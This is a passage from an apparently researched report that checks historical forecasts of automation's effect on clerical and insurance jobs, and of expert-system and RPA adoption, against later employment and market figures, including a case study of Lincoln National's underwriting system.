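| Billing and posting clerks | 513.8 | 607.0 (+18.1%) | 429.8 (−16.3%) |
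| Executive secretaries and assistants | 873.9 | 863.4 (−1.2%) | 502.8 (−42.5%) |
| Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks | 52.2 | 50.5 (−3.2%) | 12.0 (−77.0%) |

The Bureau got the direction right for six of the eight occupations. Of the four it expected to shrink, all but underwriters did, and those three shrank far more than it projected. It expected executive secretaries to lose about one job in 80, and they lost more than two in five.

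The number of claims adjusters, who investigate losses and negotiate settlements, grew substantially, while the clerks who process claims and policy changes gained only 2,300 jobs between 2012 and 2024, 11 percent of the predicted 20,600. Total US employment grew by about 17 percent over the same period, so the clerks' share of all jobs fell. This partly fits the common view that routine work is easier to automate than judgment, but the number of clerks did not fall.

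The comparison has several weaknesses. The latest counts fall two or three years after the target date, and the pandemic came in between. The boundaries of some categories may have shifted slightly, which matters most for small ones such as credit clerks. The last four occupations in the table were included because the Bureau discussed them in 2025 as jobs that AI was likely to affect, so the selection probably favors jobs that were already shrinking.

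The later counts omit two of the largest back-office occupations in the 2012 table, so their projections are not scored here. The Bureau projected that data-entry keyers would fall by 24.6 percent, from 220,300 to 166,100, and that bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks would rise by 11.4 percent, from 1.8 million to 2.0 million. The bookkeeping projection was probably too high, since billing clerks do related work and their numbers fell. Atalay reports that by 2019 the Bureau instead expected financial clerks, the wider group that includes bookkeepers, to lose at least 10 percent of their share of all jobs by 2029.

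### Atalay's audit

A handful of occupations can't show whether the projections or the scores work in general. Atalay tested both on the whole economy by calculating how much of the variation in occupations' growth rates between 2010 and 2019 each explained, with 100 percent meaning perfect prediction. Growth means the change in an occupation's share of all jobs, which excludes the general expansion of the 2010s.

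The Bureau's projections accounted for 25.6 percent of the variation and Frey and Osborne's scores for 18.5 percent. An index of how easily companies could move each job abroad accounted for 6.5 percent. The index averaged Alan Blinder's ratings with those of two other economists. In the previous decade, 2000–10, the Bureau's projections had accounted for 16.3 percent.

Combining the projections with Frey and Osborne's scores raised the figure to 33.9 percent, 8.3 points more than the projections alone. The gain is less than half of what the scores explained by themselves, because occupations with high automation scores tended to be ones the Bureau already expected to do badly. The scores also closely tracked an older measure of how routine a job is, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match).

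The automation scores contained information that the Bureau's projections had missed, but almost two-thirds of the variation remained unexplained. The gain from combining the scores with the projections may be slightly overstated, because Atalay fitted the combination to the same decade used to test it.

This kind of test measures whether forecasters ranked occupations in the right order, not whether they got the size of the changes right. A forecaster who expected half of all jobs to disappear could score as well as one who expected slow growth if both ranked the occupations the same way.

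On Atalay's fitted line, an occupation with an automation score of 0 gained an average of 10.5 percent in its share of jobs over the nine years, and one with a score of 0.99 lost about 12 percent. Total employment grew by about 15 percent over the same period, from 141.9 million to 162.8 million, so a group that lost 12 percent of its share would have ended up with about 1 percent more jobs than it started with. In the 2010s, occupations with near-certain automation scores therefore typically kept about the same number of jobs.

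These percentages are averages over broad categories. Atalay merged hundreds of detailed occupations into 100 groups, which put underwriters in with accountants and other financial specialists. With finer categories, every measure predicted less well. Employment forecasts for a single occupation are therefore likely to be less accurate than these percentages suggest.

### Handel's 27 occupations

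Handel collected 27 occupations that widely cited authors on robots and AI had named as examples of jobs at risk. He then compared the Bureau's 2008 projections for 2018 with actual employment that year.

Taken together, the projections were excellent. The Bureau expected the group to grow by 7.8 percent, and it grew by 7.5 percent, to 33.5 million jobs. Individual occupations were another matter:

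| Change in jobs | 1999–2009 | Projected for 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% |

Customer service representatives and telemarketers both work mainly by phone, and both appeared on lists of jobs at risk. Customer service representatives gained 720,000 jobs, while telemarketers lost half of theirs. The Bureau projected the right direction for both but badly underestimated the size of the changes, which were 180 percent of the projected change for customer service representatives and 460 percent for telemarketers. Its telemarketer projection two years later was worse. Atalay notes that in 2010 the Bureau projected 7 percent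 growth over the next decade, but the number of telemarketers fell by almost half.

The Bureau got the direction right for 16 of the 26 occupations for which Handel could compare projection and outcome. Twelve occupations shrank, some only slightly, and the Bureau had projected a decline for four of them. Five lost more than a tenth of their jobs. The Bureau had projected much smaller losses for three of these and growth for the other two. Its cautious method rarely projected declines that did not happen, but it missed most of the actual declines. This supports Frey and Osborne's argument, which Handel set out to examine, that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology.

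However, most of these declines were not new. Handel's figures for 1999–2009 allow a comparison between the Bureau's projections and a simple forecast that each occupation will grow or shrink as fast as it did in the previous ten years. The simple forecast was closer for 13 of the 26 occupations, including all five of the steep declines, and the Bureau was closer for the other 13. The simple forecast did badly on occupations whose growth slowed, such as interpreters and loan officers. The comparison is slightly rough because Handel took the earlier figures from a survey that leaves out the self-employed. Still, the Bureau seems to have expected shrinking occupations to level off when they kept shrinking.

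Handel's main conclusion was that employment in these occupations showed little sign of a new wave of job losses. An occupation that shrinks by about 25 percent a decade loses close to half of its jobs in 20 years. Between 1999 and 2018, 15 percent of the 669 occupations he could track shrank that fast, and they had held 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. Only 21 occupations, with 1 percent of jobs, shrank by half or more per decade. Steep declines were also more common in small occupations than in large ones, so a forecast that a large clerical occupation will halve in ten years describes something that very rarely happened in those two decades.

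For customer service representatives, however, the Bureau underestimated first the occupation's growth and then its decline. In 2019 there were 3.02 million representatives, and the Bureau projected a 2 percent decline by 2029. By 2024 the number had already fallen by 7 percent, to 2.81 million.

### How the Bureau has treated AI since 2025

In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (February 2025), Bureau economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen used two past decisions to explain how they judge a new technology. When digital cameras were about to replace film, the Bureau cut its projection for photographic process workers, although past data did not yet show a decline. It projected that their number would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, but it fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, the Bureau did not adjust its truck driver projections for self-driving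 trucks because it judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay them. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. Both decisions were right in direction, but the Bureau expected less than half of the decline in photographic process workers even though it acted early, which fits the pattern in Handel's figures.

In the same article, the economists applied this approach to claims work. Insurers already used drones to photograph damage, and the economists expected AI to turn the photographs into a first estimate of the payout and to summarise policies and other documents. They projected that the number of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators would fall 4.4 percent from 2023 to 2033, and the number of auto damage appraisers 9.2 percent.

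The Bureau has repeated the forecast of decline in each annual edition since. For adjusters and appraisers together, the figures are:

| Projection period | Jobs at the start | Projected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 355,700 | 339,500 |
| 2024–34 | 365,300 | 346,300 |
| 2025–35 | 389,700 | 367,900 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected an AI-related fall in the number of claims workers, but employment rose by 34,000 in the first two years. The Bureau still projects a decline, but its latest projection ends with more claims workers than there were when it first projected the fall. Two years is too short to judge a ten-year forecast, and the Bureau notes that demand for adjusters also depends on the number of floods, fires and other disasters. The number of auto damage appraisers did fall, from 10,500 in 2023 to 9,200 in 2024. That is below the 9,500 projected for 2033, although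 a count this small can change a good deal from one year to the next.

Expected job losses in office work are larger in number but still gradual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs from 2025 to 2035, the largest loss of any major occupational group. That is a 4.0 percent decline, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent. The previous edition, for 2024–34, projected a similar loss of 761,900 jobs. At the time, the Bureau named billing clerks, customer service representatives and secretaries among the workers whose productivity AI would raise.

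Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reported on 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs between them. Their employment fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives and some types of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs, for a second year. The gap is in the direction the Bureau expected, but it is small and covers a short period, and some of these occupations had been shrinking before generative AI arrived.

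The Bureau's projections assume that the economy will be at full employment in the final year and that technology will keep advancing at its historical pace. The second assumption matters more for AI than for most earlier technologies. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the method would show more output and the same number of jobs. The projections could reflect larger gains in some industries than in others, but the Bureau says it has no data to estimate the differences. It also warns that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The projected 4 percent fall in office jobs therefore assumes that AI spreads like earlier technologies, and the Bureau offers no estimate for a faster spread.

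In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing a separate measure of AI exposure alongside its new projections. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* rates the exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. The Bureau had previously used exposure scores only to choose which occupations its analysts should study, according to its *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections*.

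The classes combine five outside sources. Three are theoretical and rate how well AI's abilities match an occupation's tasks or the abilities it needs. The other two use records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, matched to tasks or work activities. The Bureau ranked the occupations within each source from 0 to 1, estimated 211 missing ranks from the other sources, and took one median rank for the theoretical sources and another for the usage sources. A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations with similar medians into the four classes. TechInformed reported that the highest class contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, including customer service representatives.

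The Bureau is more explicit about what its classes mean than Frey and Osborne's readers were about the earlier scores. It says a class does not forecast employment, wages, productivity or adoption, and does not separate AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one. Because the Bureau built the classes from ranks, some occupations would be in the top class even if AI could do very little, and a general improvement in AI would not necessarily move any occupation up. The theoretical ratings also assume AI no more capable than the systems available in mid-2023, before companies had done much with AI agents.

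## Vendor and analyst forecasts of sales and adoption, checked against later figures

Software can change the number of clerks only after companies buy it and use it. Vendors, market researchers and consultants have forecast dollar sales or the percentage of companies using a product. Governments seldom count either, so the later figures often come from the same kinds of firms that made the forecasts. Most of the forecasts cover business in general, although insurers were active buyers of expert systems in the 1980s.

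### The expert-systems market

Gill wrote in *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) that a market predicted to be worth $4 billion had turned out to be about a tenth of that size. The origin of the $4 billion figure remains unclear, and the abstract doesn't name the forecaster or the target year, so this is a weaker test than a forecast with a known author and date.

In 1983 the research firm International Resource Development forecast that revenue from all AI hardware, software and services would grow from $70 million that year to $8 billion within ten years, according to *IRD Report* (Laws, 1983), a post to an online discussion group. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a study for Congress based on a survey and expert advice, estimated the 1993 world market for AI systems at about $900 million, or about a tenth of the forecast.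 That estimate includes systems that companies and government agencies built for themselves. Vendors' sales were about a third of the total, or less than a twentieth of the forecast.

On the broader figure, the market still grew by about 29 percent a year, but meeting the forecast required 61 percent. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of nine. Forecasts for young markets often apply a high growth rate to a small starting figure, so an error in the rate that looks tolerable after one year becomes very large after ten.

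A shorter-term forecast, INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), was also too high. The market-research firm drew on interviews with AI vendors and on press and government reports. It expected spending on AI software and services to rise from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. Expert-system applications would account for $455 million of that, up from $55 million. But according to the Commerce Department, North American vendors sold only slightly more than $200 million of AI in 1993, three years after the forecast period ended. Their revenue had more than doubled since 1988, so the 1990 figure was probably lower. If 1990 sales were at most $200 million, then at most 11 percent of the growth INPUT forecast occurred.

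That comparison is inexact because INPUT expected more than half the money to go to professional services, such as custom development, and the Commerce Department may have counted some of that work as in-house. But even with all in-house development included, the North American market was about $600 million in 1993.

The largest forecast, which also looked furthest ahead, came from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. It estimated that "thinking" computers would be a $126 billion business by 2005, according to Associated Press' *A Reasonable Expectation* (1986). KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* reported a later estimate by Business Communication Company of $11.9 billion for 2002, with 12.2 percent annual growth after that. At that rate, the market would reach about $17 billion in 2005, roughly a seventh of Arthur D. Little's forecast. The later estimate includes decision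 support systems and software agents as well as expert systems, so the gap would be larger under a narrower definition.

| Forecast | Amount forecast | Later estimate | Forecast ÷ later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, all AI, 1993 | $8 billion | $900 million in 1993 | 9 |
| INPUT, AI software and services, 1990 | $885 million | $200–600 million in 1993 | 1.5 to 4 |
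| Arthur D. Little, "thinking" computers, 2005 | $126 billion | about $17 billion in 2005 | 7 |
| Unnamed forecaster, expert systems, year unknown | $4 billion | $350 million in 1993 | 11 |

The last row uses the Commerce Department's estimate of $350 million for expert systems in North America. It fits Gill's "order of magnitude" only because it includes $171 million of in-house development. Vendors' sales and licence fees came to $150 million, about a twenty-seventh of the $4 billion forecast. Expert systems made up 58 percent of the North American AI market that year. The same share of International Resource Development's $8 billion forecast would be about $4.7 billion, so the $4 billion may come from a forecast of that kind, though this is a guess.

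Some forecasters were more cautious and did better. Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983), consultants at the firm Butler Cox, called expert systems a primitive technique that would "not revolutionise data processing during the next five years". Butler Cox (1987) said this had been correct, and the small sales figures support the claim. It then told managers that expert systems were a business opportunity "now", which was poor timing, at least for anyone selling them. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), in *Expert systems*, described 1987–88 as a terrible period in which all four of the leading new American software companies lost money and cut staff.

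INPUT foresaw several of the obstacles in 1985. A software package for building expert systems could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation. INPUT also warned that a shortage of specialists who could turn an expert's knowledge into rules might halt development, but it still forecast growth of 50 percent a year. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), a thesis based partly on more than 20 interviews with people in the industry, explains more fully what went wrong. Most vendors sold general tools and left customers to build their own systems, which few could do without months of paid help. The tools were also often written in Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers but known to few corporate programmers, which made it hard to connect an expert system to the databases it needed.

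### How vendors' estimates became market figures

Phillips found that reputable magazines gave very different figures for the AI industry's revenue in the same year. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from a monthly Cutter Information Corp. newsletter for managers and developers, shows how such figures were produced. The newsletter's staff asked vendors about their sales, customers and employees, and talked to selected companies that used the software. They then checked old notes, telephoned a few people, consulted published estimates of the market's size, and finally "massaged" the data until it seemed more or less consistent.

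The newsletter said that it did not believe any specific number was correct and that its past figures had usually turned out a little high. Many vendors had become reluctant to share their figures, partly because 1989 had gone worse than several of them expected, and this delayed the 1990 issue. If the vendors that stop answering are the ones with poor sales, an estimate based on the remaining answers will tend to be too high.

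The newsletter had also published projections for 1989, which it compared with its new estimates:

| Tools for building expert systems | Growth projected for 1989 | Growth estimated afterwards | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized tools, copies sold | +2,500 | +1,000 | 40% |
| Mainframe tools, copies sold | +225 | +62 | 28% |
| Mainframe tools, income | +$14 million | +$11 million | 79% |
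| Lisp tools, copies sold | +200 | +70 | 35% |
| Lisp tools, income | +$3 million | +$2.5 million | 83% |

The newsletter's projections were poor for the number of copies but much closer for income, mainly because vendors earned more per copy than it had assumed. For mainframe tools, average income per copy rose from about $63,000 to $93,000. Income from the cheapest tools, which ran on personal computers, fell from $11 million to $6.5 million, although the newsletter had projected a rise.

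One of the starting figures was also wrong. The newsletter had put 1988 sales of mid-sized tools at 4,500 copies, but cut this to 3,500 after discovering that some were European sales. Its new estimate for 1989 was 4,500. The text gives 1989 income from mid-sized tools as about $30 million, but the summary table gives $23.5 million. The research firm Ovum, where Johnson and colleagues worked, published figures about twice as high as the newsletter's. The newsletter attributed the difference to discounts and site licences that Ovum had probably ignored.

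Despite these misses, the newsletter graded eight of its eleven predictions for 1989 as right and one as mostly right. Among the eight was its prediction that Lisp machine vendors and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear", although it estimated that sales of Lisp tools had risen. It was also right that the market would grow slowly, but the same forecasters had projected much faster growth for most types of tool. Broad predictions are easier to get right than numerical ones, and generous grading makes a forecaster's record look better.

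For 1990 the newsletter declared the "AI winter" over and projected that tool vendors' income, including consulting, would rise from $105 million to $141 million. (It printed $131 million, but its components add up to $141 million.) The Commerce Department estimated vendors' expert-system sales in 1993 at $150 million, only slightly more than the newsletter had projected for 1990. The two figures cover slightly different things, but growth was clearly slower than the newsletter expected. Its forecast relied on mainframe tools, whose income it expected to nearly double in 1990. The Commerce Department attributed much of the AI vendors' losses in 1989–92 to the collapse of the mainframe business.

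### Deloitte's surveys of RPA, 2017 to 2020

RPA forecasters had better data on buyers because consultancies surveyed those buyers every year. Deloitte's surveys are the most useful for checking a forecast because the firm predicted adoption in one survey and reported adoption in later ones. Deloitte also sells RPA installation and support.

Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* is based on a September 2017 online survey of invited organisations around the world. Of 424 respondents, 53 percent had started their "RPA journey" and another 19 percent planned to adopt RPA within two years, which would bring the total to 72 percent. Deloitte said that if adoption continued at that pace, it would be "near-universal" within five years, or by about 2022.

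The companies that had "started" included the 30 percent of respondents that had only investigated RPA or built a trial of one to five robots. Another 12 percent had run a pilot with six to ten robots, 8 percent had 11 to 50, and 3 percent had more than 50. The share with at least six robots was 22 percent in the previous year's survey, which had 143 respondents, and 23 percent in 2017, so nearly all the growth that year came from companies that were investigating RPA or running small trials.

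The table gives the results as Deloitte first published them. Scaled use means more than 50 robots in the first three surveys and more than 50 automations in the last two.

| Survey | Respondents | Started | More than 10 | More than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 143 | 45% | 9% | 0% |
| September 2017 | 424 | 53% | 11% | 3% |
| 2018 | 530 | 67% | not published | 4% |
| May 2019 | 523 | 58% | 20% | 8% |
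| Mid-2020 | 441 | 73% | 36% | 13% |

The 2018 figures are from Deloitte's *Robotic roll-outs reap results* (2018), a survey of business leaders. The 2019 figures are from Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence*, a survey of executives in 26 countries. The 2020 report, also called *Automation with intelligence*, covers executives in 29 countries.

The column for organisations that had started is not a single series, because the definition changed between 2018 and 2019, when adoption appears to fall by nine points. The 2018 figure of 67 percent counted organisations that had begun "implementing a strategy", but only 31 percent were piloting RPA or had gone further. The 2019 and 2020 figures required at least one running automation. Deloitte also revised earlier figures without explanation, giving the 2017 figure as 49 percent in its 2018 release and the 2019 figure as 48 percent in its 2020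 report.

Whether the 72 percent forecast came true depends on which later figure it is compared with. The result closest to two years after the 2017 survey was 58 percent. On that figure, the realised share of the forecast increase was 26 percent, or minus 26 percent if the restated figure of 48 percent is used. The 2020 result was 73 percent, one point above the forecast but a year late. Deloitte's summary graphic appears to date the 72 percent to 2020, in which case the forecast was on time.

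But by 2020 Deloitte was asking about "intelligent automation", which includes AI and document-reading software as well as RPA. The report says 78 percent of respondents had implemented RPA, but the chart behind that figure covers only 320 of the 441 executives surveyed, the same number whose organisations had started automating. If the other 121 organisations had no RPA, which follows from Deloitte's definition, about 57 percent of all respondents were using it.

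That is well below 72 percent, but the comparison is a little unfair to Deloitte, because the 2017 forecast would have counted organisations that had merely investigated RPA. "Near-universal" adoption by 2022 still looks doubtful. In 2020 another 16 percent of the 320 respondents planned to implement RPA within three years, which would bring the total to 68 percent by 2023 if they all did so. Near-universal use would also have required most of the 121 organisations that had not started to adopt it.

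In 2017 Deloitte gave no numerical forecast for scaled use, though it said it was surprised that so few organisations had achieved it. A year later, in *The robots are waiting*, it conceded that scaling was not happening "in the way we might have anticipated only a year ago". The share of respondents that had scaled rose from 3 to 4 percent, or from about 13 respondents in one sample to 21 in the next, which could easily be chance. Respondents most often blamed "process fragmentation" for the difficulty of scaling. Deloitte had found that work that looked standard on paper often differed between countries or business units. Each variation needs its own design or a change in how people work, so the hundredth process may be harder to automate than the first.

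Scaled use then rose to 8 percent in 2019 and 13 percent in 2020. Deloitte had said that 2020 looked like a "breakout year", and the rise of five percentage points gives that some support. The pandemic contributed to the rise, since two-thirds of respondents used automation to deal with its effects. The switch from counting robots to counting automations may also have raised the figure, because one robot can run several automations.

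Neither the number of robots nor the number of automations measures how much work the software does. Deloitte described one bank where about 150 robots did the work of at least 400 people, and a competitor that needed about 500 robots for the same work. A company with 50,000 employees and 51 small automations would count as having reached scale.

Deloitte's 2020 report also cites a forecast that the global market for automation technologies such as RPA would grow by 40.6 percent a year to reach $25.66 billion by 2027. The forecast cannot be scored yet because 2027 has not arrived. If the growth rate applies from 2020, the starting market would have been about $2.4 billion, and sales would have to multiply almost elevenfold in seven years. The AI forecasts of the 1980s also compounded an annual growth rate, and International Resource Development and INPUT used higher rates than this one.

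### Robots and 20 percent of capacity

The most quoted benefit from Deloitte's 2017 survey is that robots provide 20 percent of FTE capacity, but Deloitte described this figure in three ways. Its web summary has "an average 20% of full-time equivalent (FTE) capacity provided by robots", as if organisations had already achieved it. *Global Robotics Survey 2017* (2017) calls it an expectation that "matches the reality" for organisations that had implemented RPA. In the full report, respondents who had implemented RPA estimated that robots *could* deliver 20 percent of the capacity in their operation.

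The last version describes what respondents were estimating, so the 20 percent is a judgment of potential by people with some experience of RPA, and is closer to exposure than to labour saved. The agreement between expectation and "reality" means only that people with RPA and people still testing it made similar guesses. Organisations with more than 50 robots gave a much higher figure, 52 percent, but there were only about 13 of them, and Deloitte calls this a target. The only measured saving in that part of the report is from one client, which gained 8 percent of FTE capacity in its first round of automation, through staff turnover and moving people to other jobs.

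In the 2020 survey, the 159 organisations with more than ten automations reported an average increase of 12 percent in workforce capacity since they began automating. If their staff stayed the same, the software was doing about 11 percent of the total work (12 ÷ 112), a little over half of the 2017 estimate. That estimate had no date, so it cannot count as a failed forecast, but the 2020 figure is the closest there is to an outcome to compare it with. Deloitte's respondents in 2019 expected a 26 percent increase in back-office capacity over three years, so they would have needed rapid progress from 2020 to reach it.

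Forecasts of cost savings were more accurate. In 2019 respondents expected to cut costs by 22 percent over three years in the areas they were automating, and in 2020 organisations with more than ten automations reported that they had already cut them by 24 percent. The forecast was met, though executives were reporting on their own projects, and 36 percent of these organisations had not worked out how long automation took to pay for itself.

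These percentages apply to the operations being automated, not to whole companies. In 2017, Deloitte gave the example of a company with 50,000 employees and $20 billion in revenue, which would add over $30 million to its yearly profit by automating 20 percent of its suitable work with RPA. That is roughly $600 per employee, or 0.15 percent of revenue, a worthwhile gain that would hardly show in the company's head count.

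### First use, scaled use and who answers surveys

Forecasts for both technologies were fairly accurate about whether large organisations would try them. Deloitte's 72 percent was about right for automation in general, if perhaps a year late. Expert systems also reached many companies. The Commerce Department estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, used AI to some degree in the early 1990s, when the market was a small fraction of the size forecasters had predicted.

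Companies were much slower to move from a first system to heavy use. INPUT (1989) found that 43 percent of expert-system applications were in production and 57 percent were still in development. More than half of the production use was on personal computers, and much of it was closer to testing than to full production. INPUT found little production use on mainframes, the shared machines that held large companies' main records. Gill found that many expert systems built in the early and mid-1980s went into use but did not last.

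Some users had expected much more. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, Du Pont had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990. A manager at IBM, which had 50, expected the number to double every year. The Cutter newsletter estimated in early 1990 that there were several hundred medium and large applications and several thousand small ones. Du Pont would have had to run a large share of all these applications to meet its target, which is possible if most were small.

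The companies in Deloitte's RPA surveys were large and may not have been typical. Deloitte put the combined value of the 2017 respondents' organisations at $1.8 trillion, presumably meaning revenue, and the combined revenues of the 2018 respondents' organisations at $3.5 trillion. The average rose from about $4.2 billion to $6.6 billion, so part of the apparent growth in adoption may come from a sample of bigger firms. Companies that had bought RPA were also more likely to be in touch with Deloitte and to answer a survey about it.

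The job titles Deloitte published for respondents to the 2020 survey allow a rough test. Heads of automation made up 20 percent of respondents, and a company with a head of automation has almost certainly started automating. Leaving them all out would reduce the share that had started from 73 to about 66 percent (53 ÷ 80). It would change the share that had scaled, meaning those with more than 50 automations, from 13 percent to somewhere between zero, if heads of automation answered for all of those organisations, and 16 percent, if they answered for none. The share is probably below 13 percent, since companies with many automations are more likely to have someone in that job.

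This correction does not solve the larger problem that the remaining executives also chose to take part. It does suggest that unusually keen respondents push up the figures for both first use and scaled use. This bias weakens the evidence that adoption forecasts were right, since they may have been right only for large companies interested in automation. It strengthens the finding that few organisations got far, because even among these companies, about seven in eight had 50 automations or fewer in 2020. For a small insurer with no automation team, the 13 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

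## Follow-up studies of the systems insurers and offices installed

An insurer that put an expert system into use in the 1980s counted as an adopter from then on, whether the system lasted six months or twenty years. But a system saves labour only while people use it, and saves little if they redo its work by hand. Researchers later checked how long some of the early systems lasted, and people who built and sold these systems have described what happened to them.

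Insurers were keen buyers of expert systems. From a small sample, the Cutter newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies* estimated in early 1990 that finance accounted for 18 percent of expert-system use, compared with 34 percent for manufacturing and 24 percent for defence and other government agencies. Rowe and Wright's *Expert Systems in Insurance* (1993) found that life insurers had made the most progress in the industry and that underwriting was a favoured task for the systems.

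### How Lincoln National's system handled an application

Lincoln National, a life insurance group based in Fort Wayne, Indiana, built an underwriting system and licensed it to other insurers. *Method and apparatus for evaluating a potentially insurable risk*, a patent that DeTore, Suever and Jones applied for in 1988, describes the system in enough detail to trace how it processes an application.

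A clerk, the sales agent or the applicant types in the application as separate items of data, such as age, occupation, hobbies, income and past illnesses. Medical test results and outside reports go into the same database. A second file holds rules that differ between insurers, such as the age and policy size above which a company orders a medical examination. The main store of knowledge is an electronic version of Lincoln National's underwriting manuals. Small programs called "expert modules" are attached to it, and each deals with one illness, hobby or financial question.

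The program screens the data as they come in. DeTore and colleagues cite studies of life insurance in which 5 to 9 percent of applications were "clean", meaning the insurer could accept or decline them at this point without a skilled underwriter.

For the other applications, the program lists every fact that affects how long the applicant is likely to live. It also identifies missing information, such as a blood test or a driving record, and generates requests for it. Then it assigns the case to an underwriter based on the underwriter's experience and workload and the type and size of the policy.

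Next the program tries to match each fact on its list with an entry in the manual. If the entry has an expert module, the module sets a weight (a number of points for or against the applicant) and sometimes an extra premium. If the entry has only text, the underwriter reads it on the screen and sets the weight.

The module for mountain climbers shows how detailed the rules were. It recommends declining climbers whose medical condition already calls for a higher premium, unless the insurer gives the case special consideration. It also declines those with a relevant history of alcohol, drug or driving problems, and anyone who plans to climb outside North America. If the destination is unknown, it requests a questionnaire. One of the remaining branches declines people with less than two years' experience and charges the rest an extra $5.00 per $1,000 of cover if they have climbed in Alaska,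 or $7.50 if they have not. If it is unknown whether they have climbed there, the module charges $7.50 and displays a message that the charge may come down later. Climbing more than six times a year adds $2.50. On this branch, someone with five years' experience who has never climbed in Alaska and climbs eight times a year would pay an extra $10.00 per $1,000, or $1,000 on a $100,000 policy.

When every fact has a weight, the program adds up the weights, with extra points for conditions that are more dangerous together, such as high blood pressure and diabetes. In an invented example, average mortality is 100, high blood pressure adds 50, diabetes adds 75 and the combination adds another 25. The total is 250, or two and a half times average mortality. A table that the insurer can adjust turns this total into a risk class, which determines the premium.

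Only underwriters the insurer has rated as experts can override the resulting class, and they must record the reason. Others who disagree have to pass the case to an expert. The program can also show how a change would affect expected profit. In the patent's example, a 55-year-old without symptoms wants $100,000 of cover but has a spot on the lung that might be cancer. The calculation favours declining, which loses only the $10 processing cost.

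DeTore and colleagues expected this to change who did underwriting. They wrote that people the industry did not regard as underwriters might be able to do it with the system's help.

### Where the rules ran out

Lincoln National had written modules for many conditions but not all. If a fact had no match in the manual, the underwriter could run a diagnostic module, which compared symptoms, medicines and test results and suggested the most likely condition. If that failed, the underwriter could set a weight from experience or leave the question open until more information arrived. An open question blocked the final decision, and the insurer might have to send the case to its medical director. The program was therefore least useful for rare conditions, even though ordinary underwriters needed the most help with them.

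Fixed thresholds also treat similar people very differently. Under the climbing rules, an applicant with 23 months' experience could get no cover, while one with 25 months' could get it at a price. Human underwriters use thresholds too, but they can notice when a case narrowly misses one.

The shortage of information was probably a bigger limit than either of these. In a typical mix of life insurance applications, insurers decline about 3 percent, charge more than the standard price on another 4 percent, and offer standard terms on the other 93 percent, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Risk-Appraisal Techniques for the 21st Century* (1993), the record of a panel discussion. Yet an insurer could settle at most 9 percent of applications at the first screening, so more than four in five applicants got standard terms only after more work on their files.

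That work often involved documents a computer could not read, such as handwritten doctors' reports. By 1993, laboratories could send blood and urine results as data. Richard Braun, medical director of the Lincoln National subsidiary that sold the system, told the actuaries that doctors' statements might "eventually" arrive as data too.

### Sixteen users among 38 buyers

By the time of that discussion, Lincoln National had, by its own figures, licensed its underwriting systems to 38 clients, 16 of which were using the software to underwrite cases. A survey of purchases would have found more than twice as many adopters among these clients as a survey of use. Some of the other 22 may have bought the software only recently.

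Braun expected the largest saving to come from paying fewer claims. He quoted industry figures showing that life insurers spent 58.6 percent of their money on benefits and 7 percent on home and field offices, so cutting benefits by 1 percent would save as much as cutting office expenses by about 8 percent. Consistent decisions and fewer oversights could therefore pay for the system even if the insurer kept every underwriter. He also expected the software to approve some cases by itself and fewer people to handle each application. He assumed staff costs would fall but did not say by how much.

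Braun was more specific about speed. An industry survey in 1993 found that a fully underwritten policy took about 36 days to issue. He thought the technology could cut this to about 20 days, or to 10 or 11 if insurers redesigned their work around it, but they would still have to wait for medical evidence. Much of the 36 days was presumably also waiting time, so an insurer could issue policies twice as fast without cutting the work involved by half.

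Meanwhile insurers were making underwriting more demanding. Actuaries in the same discussion said companies had begun dividing non-smokers into "preferred" and ordinary customers, each company by its own criteria. One allowed a man of 5 feet 8 inches to weigh up to 201 pounds. Another set the limit at 157 pounds, or up to 15 percent more if he passed a body-fat test. Companies had also started ordering a blood test for prostate cancer, especially for men over 50 who wanted large policies. James Keller, a Lincoln National actuary, looked forward to products that would give every applicant an individual mortality score and price. He thought the necessary precision might depend heavily on expert systems.

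Hunt and Hunt had predicted a similar response, in which some of the labour saved on each decision would go into making finer decisions. The panel discussion is evidence that insurers were moving in this direction, though it does not measure how much work the new products added.

### Syntelligence's closure

Syntelligence, a California software company, sold expert systems to banks that lent to large companies and to insurers that covered such companies. Its co-founder Peter Hart described Syntelligence's history at a meeting of industry pioneers recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018).

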